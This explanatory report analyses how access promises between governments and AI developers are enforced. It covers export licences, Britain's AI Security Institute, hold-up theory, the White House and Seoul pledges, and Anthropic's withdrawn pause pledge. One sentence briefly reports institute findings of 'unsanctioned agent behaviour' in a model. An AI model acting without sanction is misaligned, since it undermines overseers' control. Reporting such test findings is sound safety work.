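# Enforcing access promises between governments and AI developers when one side withdraws

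## What governments and AI developers promise each other, and why a promise can be withdrawn

Governments and companies that develop AI exchange promises. A developer may offer early access to a model, a safety tool or an investment. A government may offer a contract, computing power, an export licence or lighter regulation. An access commitment is a promise to let another party use or test a model, computing power or a safety tool. It is reciprocal if it is made in return for something, even if nobody wrote the exchange down. A party withdraws when it stops doing what it promised. Withdrawal is a breach only if the promise was legally binding and gave the party no right to stop. Much of the trouble arises because the two sides seldom deliver at the same time.

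G42, the leading AI company of the United Arab Emirates, wanted American chips, but US export rules restricted access to them. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that G42 would phase out hardware from Huawei, the Chinese supplier that US officials distrust, as Fortune (2023) reported. L'Orient Today, citing a Washington think tank, reports that G42 proved this by having workers dismantle and discard the Huawei equipment in front of officials from Microsoft, its new American partner. A White House official called the turn to Microsoft a development "that we want to encourage", according to Fortune (2024), which falls short of a promise. The US government approved chips for a Microsoft-run site in the Emirates in December 2024. In May 2026 the Emirati ambassador announced that a "first batch of advanced chips" had arrived, as The National's *UAE receives first shipment of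 Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) records. If US officials had changed their minds in between, G42 could have gone back to Huawei, but it would have paid for its equipment twice. Because G42 took that risk, removing the equipment was a concession, meaning something a party gives up in reliance on the other's promise.

### What a party can take back

The first mover's risk depends on what it has handed over. Most offers include something the giver can stop providing at any time and something it cannot take back.

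| Offer | Who makes it | What the giver can take back | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developer | Access to the next model | What the testers learned from the last one |
| Safety tool | Developer | Updates, support, use through the developer's servers | A copy that the government runs itself |
| Investment | Developer | Money it has not yet spent | Buildings, and equipment it has scrapped |
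| Procurement contract | Government | Future orders | Payment for finished work |
| Computing power | Government | Future machine time | Training runs that have ended |
| Export licence | Government | Future shipments | Chips already in the buyer's data centre |
| Lighter regulation | Government | Its restraint, from the day a new law applies | The period in which no law applied |

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has experienced both halves of the first row. AISI is a government body that does pre-release testing, in which outsiders evaluate a model before the public can use it. It works on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, gave AISI access to its Mythos 5 model, and AISI later published findings on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" in it. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without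 giving AISI access beforehand, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relays a Financial Times report. AISI still had what it had learned from Mythos 5.

A party other than the one that granted access can cut it off. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports, citing a Politico story, that later the same month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold further models back from AISI until US authorities had tested them. If the report is right, AISI, a British body with a working relationship with both companies, stood to lose access because of a request from a third party to which it had promised nothing.

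A developer can withdraw a model even after it goes on sale, because customers usually reach it through the developer's own servers. In June 2026 Anthropic took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline days after unveiling them. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, explains that it did so to comply with a US directive against their use by foreign nationals. Chips in a foreign data centre are much harder to recall.

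A government that regulates lightly in return for testing access cannot fully reverse that concession. Parliament can pass next year the bill it dropped this year, but by then developers have already released models and the government has used up its bargaining power. The developer also keeps the benefit of the months it operated without the law.

### The ladder of instruments

The same promise can take several legal forms, and the form determines who can act if one side withdraws. The weakest is the public pledge, in which a company or a minister announces an intention and the other side generally has no right to sue over it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection regulator, can act against a company whose public statements deceive consumers. It typically obtains an order to stop, with financial penalties if the company violates the order. This protects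 consumers, but only indirectly helps a government that relied on the pledge. No comparable agency polices pledges that governments make to companies, so a developer's remedy is to publicise the withdrawal and withhold its own voluntary cooperation.

Precise wording can strengthen a pledge without making it more binding. In December 2026 six companies met US officials to discuss an accord on AI safety controls. According to the White House account quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by January 31, 2027. Anyone can check whether a company met a deadline, so missing one somewhat damages its reputation. "Will aim to" reduces even that damage, because a company that misses the date may still have kept its pledge.

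A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of intended cooperation, one step more formal than a pledge. Drafters usually word it so that it isn't legally binding, in which case neither party can sue the other for stopping, but each can stop in return. A court may still find a contract in a document called a memorandum if its terms are definite, each side gives something and both meant to be bound. A memorandum mostly adds detail to a pledge about who sends what to whom and under what confidentiality, which makes a withdrawal visible. ITPro quotes a letter that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee chair after the Mythos 5.1 episode, saying that the institute "maintains long-standing arrangements" to test models from major developers. That phrase describes a practice, not a right.

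A contract is the first of these forms of promise whose withdrawal can be a breach, and it gives the disappointed party its own claim. The usual remedy is damages, a sum meant to put that party where performance would have put it. Courts order performance only exceptionally. Much depends on the terms, however. US government procurement contracts normally allow termination for convenience, which lets the government end the contract without any fault by the supplier and pay only limited costs, excluding the profit the supplier expected on the remaining work. A contract's stated value may also be only a maximum. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for the US Congress, report that four American AI companies signed contracts with the Defense Department in July 2025 worth "up to" $200 million each, which does not commit the department to spend that much.

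A government can also hurt a supplier by means outside the contract. In February 2026, after a dispute over limits on military use, the Defense Secretary announced a supply chain risk designation against Anthropic. Such a designation bars a supplier's products from certain government contracts. Anthropic sued, with mixed results. Winstar is the leading American case on a separate question, whether a government must pay when its own later law prevents it from keeping its contract.

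A developer's promise is strongest when it is written into statute, because a regulator or prosecutor can then enforce it with fines or a court order, and some statutes let private parties sue as well. A government's promise is less secure even in statute, because a later legislature can ordinarily repeal what an earlier one enacted. An executive order is easier still to undo, since the next president can revoke it without the legislature.

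The ladder ranks only legal force, which can differ from the actual pressure on a company. The executive order on AI that President Trump signed in June 2026 set out what it described as a voluntary arrangement, in which developers could let the federal government vet their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Later that month OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved, and said it did so at the administration's request. Two weeks earlier, as O'Brien recounts, the Commerce Department had "effectively banned" Anthropic's strongest model. OpenAI said the arrangement should not become "the long-term default". A company in that position can legally refuse a request but may still think refusal unwise.

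### Hold-up and hostages

Instead of withdrawing, one side can demand better terms after the other has made an investment or concession it cannot recover. This is called hold-up. *The holdup game* (2020), a book chapter, credits Victor Goldberg with reviving the term in 1976 and names *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, a 1978 article by Klein, Crawford and Alchian, as the classic citation.

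Their example is a printing press. Its owner installs it for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, and its purchase price, spread over its life, adds another $4,000, so the owner just breaks even. A second publisher nearby would pay at most $3,500. The press would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day if it were moved elsewhere. The first publisher can therefore cut its payment to a little over $3,500 and still have its pages printed, because the owner has no better offer. The publisher gains almost $2,000 a day that the owner had counted on. Klein and colleagues call this amount the appropriable part of the quasi rent. The quasi rent is what an installed asset earns above its running costs and its value elsewhere, which here is $5,500 − $1,500 − $1,000 = $3,000 a day. Without the second publisher, the whole $3,000 would be at risk.

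The press owner can also push the publisher for a higher rent by alleging breakdowns or high maintenance costs, because a newspaper cannot wait weeks for another press. He can even threaten to remove the press. That would break the contract and a court might forbid it, but the threat is still credible because even a short interruption would cost the publisher a great deal.

G42 was in roughly the same position as the press owner, because a data centre cleared of Chinese equipment had special value to one counterparty, the US government, which controlled the licences. Between the break with Huawei and the relaxation of the chip rules in July 2026, the Emirates also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States and fought on its side against Iran, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. One could read this as the United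 States demanding more from a buyer that could no longer turn back. It may equally have been ordinary bargaining over a much larger prize, and the Emirates had their own reasons for the war and the investments. *The holdup game* treats the problem as well defined in theory but is more cautious about identifying it in real cases. The same caution applies here, since outside observers can see the terms change but have to guess why.

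Much of the damage from hold-up happens before anyone makes a demand. A party that fears hold-up will invest less, or pay for standby facilities it would not otherwise need. Klein and colleagues remark in a footnote that the problem's relevance to private investment in politically unstable, "opportunistic" countries is "painfully obvious". A developer with doubts about a government customer will hesitate to build a version of its model for classified networks. A testing institute that might lose access next month has less reason to hire specialists in one company's systems.

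Their preferred solution is common ownership. If the publisher owns the press, there is no separate press owner, so neither side can hold up the other. A government and a developer can seldom merge, although G42's reported plan to become a US company under mostly American ownership goes some way in that direction. The alternative is a long-term contract, backed by the courts or by the prospect of future business. Courts are slow and expensive. Klein and colleagues cite Westinghouse, which cancelled its uranium-supply contracts and was still in litigation over them nearly three years later. For that reason, they argue, businesses generally also rely on the knowledge that a firm that cheats will lose later orders.

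Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, examined another kind of security, the hostage, which is something of value that a party puts at risk to back its promise and loses if it withdraws. Williamson distinguishes credible commitments, which are reciprocal acts that protect a relationship, from credible threats, which are one side's attempts to pre-empt an advantage. Both appear mainly alongside irreversible, specialised investments. A hostage lowers the profit from withdrawing, and if it passes to the injured party, it also compensates that party for some of the harm. Deposits and staged delivery are everyday examples.

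A developer that deposits money with a government as security must trust the government to return it, which is a smaller version of the original problem. One-sided hostages are common in practice, but they give the wrong kind of security. A company that has built a data centre abroad has given the host government a hostage, and if it got nothing comparable in exchange, it has mainly made it easier for the government to extract concessions from it.

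### When a promise enforces itself

*A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) gives a rule for agreements with no court and no hostage: a party stops if and only if its gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. No outsider decides whether a violation has occurred or sets a penalty.

Put numbers on it. Cooperation is worth 10 a round to each side. A side that waits for the other to deliver and then withdraws gets 25 once and nothing afterwards. Let *d* be the weight it puts on the next round, including the chance that there is one. Cooperating for as long as the relationship lasts is then worth

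10 + 10*d* + 10*d*² + … = 10/(1 − *d*).

Cooperation lasts if 10/(1 − *d*) is at least 25, so *d* must be at least 0.6. If *d* reflects only the chance of another round, the parties must expect at least two and a half rounds, counting the present one.

At *d* = 0.9, continuing is worth 100 and withdrawing is worth 25, so a sensible party continues. Suppose an election then brings in a government that may drop the arrangement at any time, so that each further round has only a 50% chance of happening. With *d* at 0.5, continuing is worth 20, and withdrawing is worth more. The developer faces the same payoffs and may decide to withdraw first. A rival supplier can have the same effect. If the government can turn to another company next year, the present supplier can no longer count on a next round and has less reason for restraint. Telser's (2009) chapter on the same theory, *A theory of self-enforcing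 agreements*, begins with Machiavelli's advice that a ruler need not keep faith "when the reasons which made him bind himself no longer exist".

A brief fall in *d* makes withdrawal pay only if it is very large. Suppose an election is one round away, and *d* is 0.5 for that round but returns to 0.9 if the arrangement survives the vote. Continuing is then worth 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 60, still well above 25. Withdrawal would pay only if *d* fell below 0.15 for that round. In this example, a lasting loss of confidence is therefore a greater threat to the arrangement than elections by themselves.

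Rivals also change what comes after withdrawal. A government that drops one developer and gets a value of *v* a round from another, starting in the next round, receives 25 + 9*v* when *d* is 0.9. That exceeds 100 once *v* passes about 8.3, so the government will leave even a stable relationship if the substitute is nearly as good. By May 2026, about two months after its break with Anthropic, the Defense Department had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho. These agreements don't prove that the rivals caused the break, but three other developers already held Pentagon contracts of the same size when the dispute began, so the department was unlikely to be left with nothing.

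At *d* = 0.5, withdrawing is worth 5 more than cooperating, so a party will keep cooperating if withdrawing would also forfeit a hostage worth more than 5. The hostage only has to exceed that difference, which may be far less than the value of the whole deal.

The example's harshest assumption is that one withdrawal ends everything, which did not happen in a recent commercial case. In August 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to a coding tool that SpaceX now owned, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. It proposed a November cutoff, extended access for a time, and in December signed a new agreement with stronger protections on the use of its models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. Parties that expect to reconcile later risk less by withdrawing, and they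 can use notice of withdrawal to negotiate.

### Voluntary commitments with a sanction attached

Telser's parties have no enforcer. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, *Technology in Society*, 2021) presents a game model that adds one and lets the players choose whether to submit to it. Two developers race for a prize. Each round, a developer plays either SAFE, which costs money and moves it forward at speed 1, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and moves it at a higher speed, *s*. The first to finish takes the prize, or the two share it if they tie, but a developer that played UNSAFE loses all its gains with some probability, the risk of disaster. The players belong to a population of 100 whose members tend to copy successful strategies.

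Whether safe or unsafe behaviour is better for the developers as a group depends on that risk. With *s* at 1.5, the value in the main runs, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones if the risk is below one third (in general, 1 − 1/*s*). Above about 78 percent (1 − 1/(3*s*)), safe behaviour is better for the group and also prevails in the population. Between these thresholds, developers face a dilemma. Both would be better off safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize.

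Punishing all unsafe play reduces the dilemma, but it also suppresses risk-taking in the low-risk zone, where risk-taking is beneficial in the model. A regulator may not know which zone a technology is in. Han and colleagues therefore let the two developers agree beforehand to play SAFE. The agreement takes effect only if both join, and the sanction, a cut in speed, applies only to a developer that joins and then breaks the agreement. Either the other developer imposes the sanction, which also slows its own progress somewhat, or an outside institution does.

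With this option, developers that openly refuse to commit dominate at low risk. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, developers that commit, keep their word and punish cheats win. At higher risk, developers that are safe without any agreement take over. The combination comes close to the best outcome for the group in every zone, and the abstract claims benefits "in all scenarios" of a short race. The results depend a good deal on the strength of the sanction. When punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers that commit and then cheat survive. When the institution's penalty is half as large, safety in the dilemma zone improves less.

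Several assumptions limit what a government or a developer can take from this model. Its parameters are illustrative, not estimated from real AI companies. It assumes that the punisher always sees cheating. It also assumes that a disaster costs only the reckless developer's own gains, so unsafe play can count as acceptable in the model at a risk of up to one in three. Counting harm to the public would shrink this low-risk zone, perhaps to nothing. Finally, the model covers only pairs of players, though Han and colleagues expect the same qualitative results with more.

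In Han and colleagues' model, both players are developers who promise each other the same thing, which is its most important gap for access commitments. In the institutional version, a body outside the race, such as the European Union or the United Nations, does the punishing. But a government that has promised chips, contracts or restraint is a party to the exchange, and it may also control the developer's licence and write the law under which the developer would complain. Han and colleagues expect legal contracts to secure compliance, which is plausible between two companies under one legal system but much less certain when a state withdraws.

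## The White House and Seoul pledges, 2023–2026

AI developers made their best-known promises to governments as public pledges, the weakest kind of instrument. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced a second set of commitments, made by sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul. All seven original signatories signed again, along with newcomers such as xAI, Mistral and G42.

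### What the companies promised

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to red-team their models, which means having testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. They would protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy. They would reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what their models can do. They also promised to share information about risks, research harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

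The White House pledges of July 2023 promised governments little access. The companies agreed to draw on "independent domain experts" for testing, but not to let governments do any testing themselves. They agreed only to "work toward" sharing information about risks with governments and one another. The reporting promise is firmer, since they "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", including safety evaluations. But the scope covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market, so companies did not have to report on any other new model.

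The legal language is just as cautious. The commitments are "voluntary", and companies "intend" them to remain in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. This wording gives the government no grounds to sue.

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is more specific. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. In paragraph IV, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep risks below those thresholds. In paragraph VIII, they agree to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks.

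Three qualifications weaken the Seoul pledge. Each company sets its own thresholds, with government input only "as appropriate". Paragraph VII lets a company withhold information if releasing it would increase risk or expose commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. The preamble also allows a company's approach to "evolve in the future" as long as it publishes its reasons. If a contract let one party change its obligations by explaining why, the other party would have very little to enforce.

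### What governments gave in return

Neither text contains a government promise to the companies. The White House signalled further regulation, calling the pledges "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Its fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, mentioned an executive order in preparation and legislation to follow. At Seoul the governments made promises mainly to each other. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to work together on risk thresholds and guidelines for testing.

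Some observers nevertheless think the companies made their pledges to secure lighter regulation. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, interprets the developers' voluntary cooperation as an attempt "to keep strict US and UK rules at bay". British events partly fit that interpretation. Computer Weekly asked the responsible department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit*). Peter Kyle, later the technology secretary, said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. According to TIME, the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate by February 2025, but the reported motive was to align with the Trump administration, not to reward the companies for their pledges.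 If the companies did exchange pledges for lighter regulation, nobody wrote the deal down, and a government that felt cheated could only go back to legislating.

In October 2023, President Biden followed the pledges with a binding measure, Executive Order 14110. It directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report on their training runs, the security of their model weights and their red-teaming results. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, which ended the presidential instruction to require these reports. The companies lost nothing, because the order had given them no benefit in exchange for their pledges.

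The pledges survived the revocation. By their own terms they last until regulation replaces them, so the revocation, if anything, prolonged them. But they lost the closest thing they had to an enforcer when the Biden White House, which in 2023 had undertaken to "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", left office.

### Scoring the White House pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the companies had done. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, each taken from the White House's own wording, and applied them to all 16 signatories, making 480 judgments in total. A company scored 1 if its own published material showed that it had met the indicator and 0 otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports and stopped collecting evidence at the end of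 2024. Two of them scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6% of the judgments. The whole group settled the rest by discussion.

| Commitment | Indicators | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
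| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

Wang and colleagues report an average company score of 52% in their published abstract but 53.3% in their results section. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed a year later than most, came last with 13%.

The two figures for model weights differ because the paper is inconsistent about Palantir's score. The abstract gives a mean of 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero. The introduction lists Palantir as one of the eleven, but the detailed table shows it with all three points. Counting those points raises the mean to 23%, which still leaves weight security in last place.

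The most telling indicator for government access is whether a company shared non-public information with the government. All 16 companies got the point for joining a safety forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies gave the government non-public information there. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the information-sharing indicator, through separate and more detailed memoranda of understanding that let the institute test their models directly.

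A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof of action, not that the company did nothing. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security for its weights has good reason to keep the details quiet, so the 17% may reflect secrecy more than weak security. Some high scores are equally hard to interpret. Many companies earned full scores for marking AI-generated sound and images because they make no models that produce them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

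The scores also cannot show whether the pledges changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect what the companies would have done anyway. The researchers recommend that future pledges state what evidence would count as fulfilment, and that companies report, perhaps after six months, on what they did for each one.

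### Gemini 2.5 Pro: a late report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and claimed that it beat rival models by "meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, the document in which developers describe a model and its safety tests. On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, a Google product head, said that the release was "experimental", that Google had already run safety tests, and that a card would come with the production launch. Days earlier, as TIME notes, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

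Google published a short model card 22 days after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with specific evaluations, which mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them. By then, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, had linked the missing report to the 2023 White House pledge in Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation* (2025).

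On 29 August 2025, about 60 British parliamentarians, including peers and members of the devolved legislatures, formally accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The campaign group PauseAI UK organised their *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the company's head. They asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to state for each release which government agencies and independent bodies had tested it, and when.

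Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. A spokesperson told Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, that the company's models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". Google also told TIME that the testers were AISI and a group of outside experts that included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It added that AISI had received the model only after the release.

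The complaint is stronger under some parts of the Seoul text than others. Paragraph I requires companies to assess risks before deployment, and Google said it had. The same paragraph calls for outside evaluation only as "appropriate", so giving AISI the model late broke no express term. The text also sets no deadline for publishing results. Google's position is weakest on paragraph VIII. For five months it had not told the public whether a government body had tested the model, and "third-party external testers" is a poor explanation of how governments were involved. Google still has a partial defence, because the paragraph doesn't require names.

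The White House text is stricter on Google in one respect, because it calls for a report on every significant public release, with no exception for experiments. It too lacks a deadline. The fairest description is that Google fulfilled its pledges late and under pressure, and that the wording of both pledges allowed it to deny having withdrawn at all.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for more capable models. Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Readers took that as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic openly withdrew this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24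 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on all developers, so if one paused while the others carried on, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats a TIME quotation from an unnamed executive, who said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

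Williams and Freund report a second reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a danger threshold, because doing so triggered expensive safeguards or even a halt. Paragraph IV of the Seoul text has the same flaw, since each company sets the thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and will now publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its models, including some that it uses only internally. It will also maintain a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents it describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Stricter measures, such as security against theft by states, became recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic promises to follow only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This resembles the agreement in Han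 and colleagues' model, which takes effect only if both developers join.

Critics doubted that the substitutes were worth as much. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said that Anthropic evidently "believes it needs to shift into triage mode with its safety plans", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), which quotes TIME. Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress. They argue that a pause would have sent a credible signal of danger, and that a report which finds the risk unacceptable but defends the release will not have the same effect. They also think that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation.

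Overall, though, they came to support the change. They had never thought a pause likely, and from its second version the old policy had a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. Their argument is persuasive about the future, but it offers little to people who had relied on the old wording. They acknowledged that Anthropic had let the pledge appear more binding than it was.

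Paragraph IV of the Seoul text is hard to reconcile with version 3.0. In 2024 Anthropic committed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, and it now declines to promise that unilaterally. Anthropic could defend this only by citing the preamble, which allows approaches to evolve if the company publishes its reasons, as Anthropic did at length. But the preamble refers to changes in how companies meet the agreed outcomes, one of which is to manage risks effectively. If it also allows a company to drop the commitment not to deploy, paragraph IV binds a company only as long as the company agrees with it. By its own account, Anthropic had not yet had to choose between pausing and falling behind when it gave up the promise.

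### Reputation as a sanction

Anthropic's change made news within a day or so. Journalists and policy specialists were criticising Google within about two weeks, but the parliamentarians' letter took another five months. PauseAI's volunteers collected signatures for it by emailing their own representatives. The signatories were individual legislators, most without government office, and had no power to penalise Google.

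The visible consequences were small. The reports on Gemini mention no fine, lost contract or lost customer. Anthropic lost the trust of some of the people who follow safety policy most closely, which matters to a company that markets itself as cautious. The US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk that same month, which was a heavy penalty, but it arose from a separate dispute.

Google at first declined to name its testers, but did so once a public letter was imminent. It published its evaluations in April after a month of criticism, though it had already said that a model card would come. Its replies to the letter, as reported in the press, did not commit it to a timetable for later models. These changes were small for a campaign of this scale, and under Telser's rule such pressure would deter only a company that gained almost nothing from the delay.

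Part of the problem is that reputational damage falls unevenly. PauseAI UK's director told TIME that the group chose Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. At the time, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which had been out since July, and Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's first one. Companies also attract more criticism for dropping a precise promise than a vague one, as Anthropic found, so other developers could reasonably conclude that promising less is safer. Williams and Freund worry that some will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

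Scorecards correct some of this because they cover the same questions for every company, but they go out of date quickly. Wang and colleagues credited Google with publishing safety evaluations, based on the evidence available at the end of 2024. Less than three months later, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing any. A scorecard would work better as a sanction if someone repeated it at every major release and governments used the results when choosing suppliers or deciding whether to legislate.

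The pledges may have had more effect as a model for legislation. Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic published the first, and Seoul's deadline probably hastened some of them. Laws in California, New York and the European Union then built on those frameworks. Anthropic now keeps a separate compliance framework for its statutory duties. It cannot remove those duties by revising its own policy, as it could the pledge to pause.

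## Britain's access to unreleased models

The White House and Seoul pledges left each company to decide how far governments could test its models, but Britain had asked for more. In November 2023 it hosted the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, where developers and governments agreed on testing for new models. It also set up AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, to do the testing. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can run evaluations on national security questions, because these require very sensitive knowledge. In return for access, Britain could therefore offer developers tests they could not run themselves.

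AISI had no power to demand a model. The British technology trade association techUK (2024) noted that the institute was not a regulator and that developers would still decide what to release. Isaac and Larter (2025) write in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that Google DeepMind has worked with AISI since the institute's foundation "to test our most capable models". However, AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release. In 2024 a House of Commons committee reported that the institute had been unable to get some companies' models for pre-release testing. Without a contract, publicity was the main sanction available, and Rowe recounts in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to identify any developer that had refused access "in contravention of the agreement" at Bletchley.

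Ministers later chose to be discreet about access. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that in October 2025 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, said AISI had tested over 30 models "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers". In January 2026 an MP asked him whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models that Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Narayan answered that the government "does not give a running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Companies probably cooperate more readily with a discreet tester. But the public then cannot tell whether a developer has stopped giving access or never gave it, and in either case the developer risks little bad press.

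### The three memoranda

In 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then oversaw AISI, signed a memorandum of understanding with each of three developers. The memoranda differ a good deal on access.

| Developer and date | What the memorandum says about AISI | What the developer might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | The parties "will continue their research collaboration" on capabilities and security risks | Joint work on online public services |
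| OpenAI, July 2025 | Cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information | Use of its models in government, and a possible part in the government's AI Growth Zones |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | The company will provide "priority technical access to its frontier models" | A possible "Gemini for Government" offer and joint work on automated laboratories |

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) does not mention testing before release. It refers to a separate partnership between Anthropic and AISI, which may have its own terms. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is vaguer, since it says only that most of its specific proposals "may" happen. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is the only one of the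 three to promise access to frontier models, and it runs for 36 months. Its promise of "priority" access does not specify how long before a release AISI gets a model, or whether it gets every model.

All three describe themselves as "voluntary, not legally binding", so a developer that stopped cooperating would breach nothing.

Britain's commitments in return are just as weak. The memoranda raise the possibility of work with government departments, but under the Google text, taking part "will neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in competitions for contracts. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, and Anthropic says the project "builds on" its memorandum. A company might reasonably see a memorandum as a way into public-sector work, but it could not hold the government to that.

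None of the three texts promises lighter regulation. Labour's election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but the government had introduced no such bill by December 2025. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion piece on a Labour-supporting site, attributes the delay to "competing priorities". According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would receive statutory powers, and the minister replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use". The delay could reflect an unspoken trade of access for lighter regulation, but it is weak evidence of one.

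The arrangement worked well for a time. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the first of the Mythos models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access for safety testing, and that it published its findings within six days of the announcement. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been among "only a handful of organisations" with access to both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

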